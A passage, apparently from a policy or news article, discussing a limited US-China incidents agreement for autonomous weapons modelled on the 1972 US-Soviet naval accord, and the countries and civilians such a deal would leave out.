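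A smaller agreement looks more feasible. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to follow rules for avoiding collisions and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed similar rules for how autonomous systems should behave when they meet and how governments should communicate after an accident. Both sides would benefit, since neither wants a malfunctioning drone to start a war, and each could observe most violations without seeing the other's software.

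Such a deal would leave out most of the world. The Philippines, whose ships regularly confront China's in the South China Sea, told the September meeting that autonomous weapons are not a matter "mainly" for the great military powers. An incidents agreement would also not protect civilians in Ukraine or Sudan. It would address accidental escalation between the two strongest competitors, and both could comply while building as many drones as they liked.
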